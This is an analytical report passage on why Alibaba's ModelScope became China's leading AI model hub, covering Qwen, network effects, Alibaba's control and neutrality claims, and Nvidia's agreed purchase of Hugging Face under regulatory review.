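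ModelScope surveyed more than 200,000 users for the report and collected about 10,000 usable responses. Of the respondents, 42% worked for small or medium-sized companies, 26% worked for companies with more than 10,000 employees, and only 11% were students. About 37% worked on the business side of AI and 35% on the technical side. People who use ModelScope for work may have been more likely to answer, so the true share of students could be higher. Even so, the survey suggests that a laboratory publishing there can reach many people who choose models for companies.

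### Advantages that rivals shared

If a rival had the same advantage as ModelScope and still fell behind, that advantage cannot explain the lead on its own. It may still have contributed, but with so few hubs to compare, nobody can say how much.

The block explains why a Chinese hub could grow so large, but not why that hub was ModelScope. An early start is also a weak explanation, because AI Studio opened at least two years before ModelScope, though at first without its own model library. OpenI's launch date is unconfirmed, so it isn't evidence either way. CCPIT Nanjing's *Nanjing Hosts AI Talent Summit 2026 and ModelScope Developer Conference*, a notice from a trade-promotion body, calls ModelScope China's first open-source model community. That may be true of hubs that take models from many publishers, and being the first such hub shortly before the block could have mattered more than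 having the oldest website.

Alibaba's cloud business gave ModelScope money and computers, but Baidu also has a cloud business, and AI Studio and OpenI offer free computing too. The amount of free computing might have helped ModelScope take the lead. Its 100 million free GPU hours equal about 3,400 GPUs running continuously from its launch to March 2026. That averages only four hours for each of the 25 million users it had by then, enough to try a model or fine-tune a small one. Comparable totals for Baidu and OpenI are unconfirmed.

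Gitee AI did not become the leading hub, even though its parent company's code host already served millions of programmers. People who store code on Gitee have no particular reason to look for models there unless the site has the ones they want.

Support in common software also helps ModelScope, and Alibaba's staff contributed some of it. For example, llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, had Hugging Face's address written into parts of its code. A code change titled *contrib: support modelscope community*, which credits a contributor with an Alibaba email address, replaced those hard-coded addresses with a single function. The function checks for a setting called MODEL_ENDPOINT, then for the older HF_ENDPOINT, and uses huggingface.co if it finds neither. A user who sets MODEL_ENDPOINT to ModelScope's address can download from there with the usual command.

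The change makes ModelScope easier to use but doesn't steer anyone towards it, because Hugging Face remains the default. The function changes only the start of the web address, so any rival hub that answers requests in Hugging Face's format can also benefit from the setting. It is unconfirmed how many people use the setting or whether it has brought ModelScope new users.

Local governments have also helped, but mostly after ModelScope was large. A ModelScope Developer Center opened in November 2025 in Hangzhou, where Alibaba is based, with shared laboratories, demonstrations and support for start-ups. China Daily's *From open-source debate to on-the-ground practice* (2026) reported that more than 60 developers had moved in within weeks, and that city officials planned to add data services, application testing and training through ModelScope. A year after the opening, Xinhua counted 249 solo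 entrepreneurs at ModelScope's Hangzhou workspace, including one who had moved from Guangzhou and built a hotel-booking app in eight months.

Nanjing hosted a ModelScope developer conference in 2026, where the city released AI policies and announced closer cooperation with Alibaba, according to CCPIT Nanjing. Such support may bring events and start-ups to ModelScope, but it came too late to explain the lead. Shanghai is courting Gitee AI's parent company in a similar way.

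### Qwen, and Baidu's late turn to open models

Alibaba's Qwen models better explain ModelScope's lead. By March 2026 ModelScope had more than 34,000 models derived from Qwen, a fifth of its library, according to *中国正在赢模型，美国仍掌握“货架”*, a 2026 article on the news site Guancha (观察者网). Qwen therefore supplied much of ModelScope's content, both directly and through models that other people built from it.

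Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes frequent updates to Qwen models on both ModelScope and Hugging Face. But of these two sites, a developer in China without a VPN can open only ModelScope, where Alibaba maintains the official Qwen pages. A Hugging Face mirror can supply the model files, but it doesn't provide the free computing that ModelScope does.

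Baidu is the most useful comparison because it had a cloud business, free computing, a teaching site and its own language models. But for more than two years it ran a site for developers while withholding its flagship models, which were the most likely to draw them there. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), describes Baidu's chief executive as one of China's strongest advocates of proprietary models until the company released ERNIE 4.5 openly in June 2025. By the end of that month, ModelScope already had 16 million users.

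The Shanghai AI Laboratory, by contrast, released its InternLM models openly but had no large commercial cloud business to support a hub. Alibaba seems to have been the only backer of a Chinese hub with both such a business and a widely used family of open-weight models. This combination is well documented, but its effect on ModelScope's growth is an inference. It also cannot explain ModelScope's launch, because Alibaba's open-source AI strategy, according to Xinhua, dates from 2023, after the launch.

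### Why a lead can grow by itself

The remaining reason for ModelScope's lead is that competitors publish their models there. More than 1,000 companies and institutions publish on ModelScope, according to Dai and colleagues. They include DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, Baidu, the start-ups MiniMax and StepFun, the video company Kuaishou and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Their releases make ModelScope more useful, but they also result from its size, since laboratories want to publish where developers already are.

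This is a network effect, in which a service becomes more valuable to each user as others join. 观察者网 describes how it works for model hubs. Good models attract developers, and a large audience of developers attracts more laboratories. Toolmakers and cloud companies then add support for the hub, making it more convenient, and people stay because everyone else is there.

A hub's lead can grow even when laboratories also publish elsewhere. Suppose nine in ten developers who use any Chinese hub visit ModelScope. A laboratory that uploads a model there reaches those nine, and a second hub adds at most the tenth. The second upload still takes work, because someone has to update the page and answer questions. Some laboratories will decide it isn't worth the trouble, and the second hub will then have fewer models and attract fewer developers. A modest early lead can grow this way until one hub becomes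 the default platform, where publishers and users go first because they expect to find each other there.

Users also add their own models, though less freely than ModelScope suggests. In its report, 96% of surveyed developers were ready to share work they had built on the community's resources, but only 46% were "very willing". The other 50% wanted certain conditions or incentives. Free GPU time may be one such incentive.

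The network effect is weaker for model hubs than for social networks, because a developer who changes hubs gets the same files and may need to edit only one line of code. A rival with the same models and better service could therefore take users from ModelScope quite quickly.

No confirmed published study or laboratory statement explains why a laboratory chose ModelScope over another Chinese hub. The available explanations concern open release in general. Meinhardt and colleagues write that open release brings researchers credibility in the global AI community, and that the success of permissively licensed models pressured competitors to follow. Gao Xi, an engineer at DeepSeek, told the Wuzhen summit that open source would bring artificial general intelligence "closer, faster". A laboratory could pursue credibility or faster progress on any hub with a large enough audience. 观察者网 says that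 a Chinese company releasing a model will almost certainly put it on ModelScope, but it gives only examples, not a count.

### Alibaba's control and the claim of neutrality

ModelScope describes itself as open, neutral and non-profit, but Xinhua says that Alibaba "founded and operates" it, and Hugging Face calls it Alibaba's own platform. The CCF helped launch ModelScope, which is consistent with Alibaba alone running it. It is unconfirmed whether the CCF still has a say in ModelScope's rules.

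"Non-profit" may mean only that the hub itself makes no profit. Alibaba can still benefit, since developers who try a model on ModelScope may later rent Alibaba's computers to run it. In *China gains ground in open AI race*, an analysis for the business site Bamboo Works, Lee notes that Qwen expands Alibaba's developer base while its cloud division sells the computing and business services needed to run the models. Alibaba's AI-related products brought in 12.4 billion yuan ($1.85 billion) in the quarter to June 2026. The company did not disclose how much of that came from Qwen, and ModelScope's contribution is unconfirmed.

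Running the hub also shows Alibaba what developers need, which is why Dai and colleagues call ModelScope an "observation tower". Alibaba can presumably see which of its competitors' models are gaining users before the public can. It also decides what appears on the front page, how search results are ordered and which models get free computing. There is no confirmed case of Alibaba using these powers against a competitor. ModelScope's terms for reviewing and removing models are also unconfirmed, including whether a publisher can appeal, so publishers have only Alibaba's promise that the hub is neutral.

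Alibaba's competitors still have good reasons to publish on ModelScope. Staying away would not keep open weights from Alibaba, and where the licence allows copying, another user could upload the model to a page the laboratory does not control. Laboratories that publish their own models can write the description, correct mistakes and answer users. Some competitors cooperate further, as Baidu's ERNIE team did when it was an invited research partner on ModelScope's report.

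### Users abroad still look to Hugging Face

Tsai says ModelScope's users come from 239 countries and regions. That shows how widely its accounts are spread, but not how many users each country has. The number of users outside China is unconfirmed.

Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2 on both ModelScope and Hugging Face in 2026. China's weather service released its Fenghe (风和) model on the same two hubs and on GitHub. Guancha (观察者网), which cites both examples, concludes that Chinese models have a home of their own on ModelScope but reach a global audience through Hugging Face.

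Hugging Face leads ModelScope even in derivatives of Alibaba's own Qwen models. By 观察者网's figures, it had more than four times as many in August 2026 as ModelScope had in March. This suggests that owning the most popular models is not enough to make a hub the global default.

Independent laboratories particularly need that foreign audience, because they have no large cloud business to earn money from free models. MiniMax, for example, has a foreign user in Humain, a Saudi state-backed company that built an Arabic model with 428 billion parameters by training MiniMax-M3 further on more than a trillion Arabic tokens (pieces of text). Lee points out that MiniMax's income from such projects will depend on licensing and service agreements, since Humain controls the customer relationships. A laboratory is unlikely to win such agreements if foreign developers never find its model.

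### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

Nvidia signed an agreement on 2 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and announced it the next day. The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's yearly revenue. Roughly $11.9 billion will go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to employees as an incentive to stay, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026).

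Huang promised that Hugging Face would remain open to models "from every model builder", which would include Chinese ones. Developers will be able to choose their own cloud services and chips without having to use Nvidia's computers.

The sale still needs regulators' approval. On 28 October Reuters reported that the US Justice Department was asking whether Nvidia would gain control of a "fundamental distribution point for AI" that it could use to hurt rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026) reports that a day later the department had not announced a challenge or a "second request", a formal demand for more information that prolongs a merger review.

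The review was still under way on 5 December. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Huang left as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November and returned on 1 December. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that the recent changes in Nvidia's leadership had not derailed the plan, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

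China's market regulator could also intervene. *英伟达抛千亿收购，中国会出手吗？* (赖, 2026) notes that the regulator may demand a filing when there is evidence that a merger could restrict competition. It has investigated Nvidia over its purchase of the networking company Mellanox. Nvidia also gave up a $40 billion bid for the chip designer Arm under pressure from regulators in several countries, including China. Arm licensed its designs to competing chipmakers, so its neutrality was central to that case, as Hugging Face's is now. Whether the Chinese regulator has asked for a filing on Hugging Face is unconfirmed.

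### Would Chinese laboratories leave?

Chinese laboratories have some reason to worry about Nvidia owning Hugging Face. 赖 warns that Nvidia could influence search rankings and default settings in ways that favour its own chips, and would see which models were gaining users. That could hurt laboratories that adapt their models to Chinese processors. Nvidia itself also warned that government restrictions on Chinese models could harm the business, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*. But Hugging Face is already an American company, so Washington could impose such restrictions with or without the sale.

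Nvidia, however, has a commercial interest in keeping Chinese laboratories on the platform it is paying for. Several of its largest customers are designing their own chips, and Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia sees open-weight models as a core source of future revenue. Chinese laboratories make many of the most popular open-weight models, so driving them away would damage the platform, although subtler favouritism towards Nvidia's chips might not.

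On ModelScope, these laboratories would still face an owner with competing interests. Alibaba sells cloud computing, develops chips and makes models that compete directly with those of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and MiniMax. A laboratory that worries about Nvidia's access to download data has at least as much reason to worry about Alibaba's.

Most leading Chinese laboratories already publish on ModelScope, so leaving Hugging Face would lose them foreign users and gain them few new ones in China. They are more likely to keep publishing on both and treat ModelScope as a backup. If the United States banned the hosting of Chinese models, the laboratories would have to direct foreign users to another site. ModelScope would be an obvious candidate because it already has their models and some accounts abroad.
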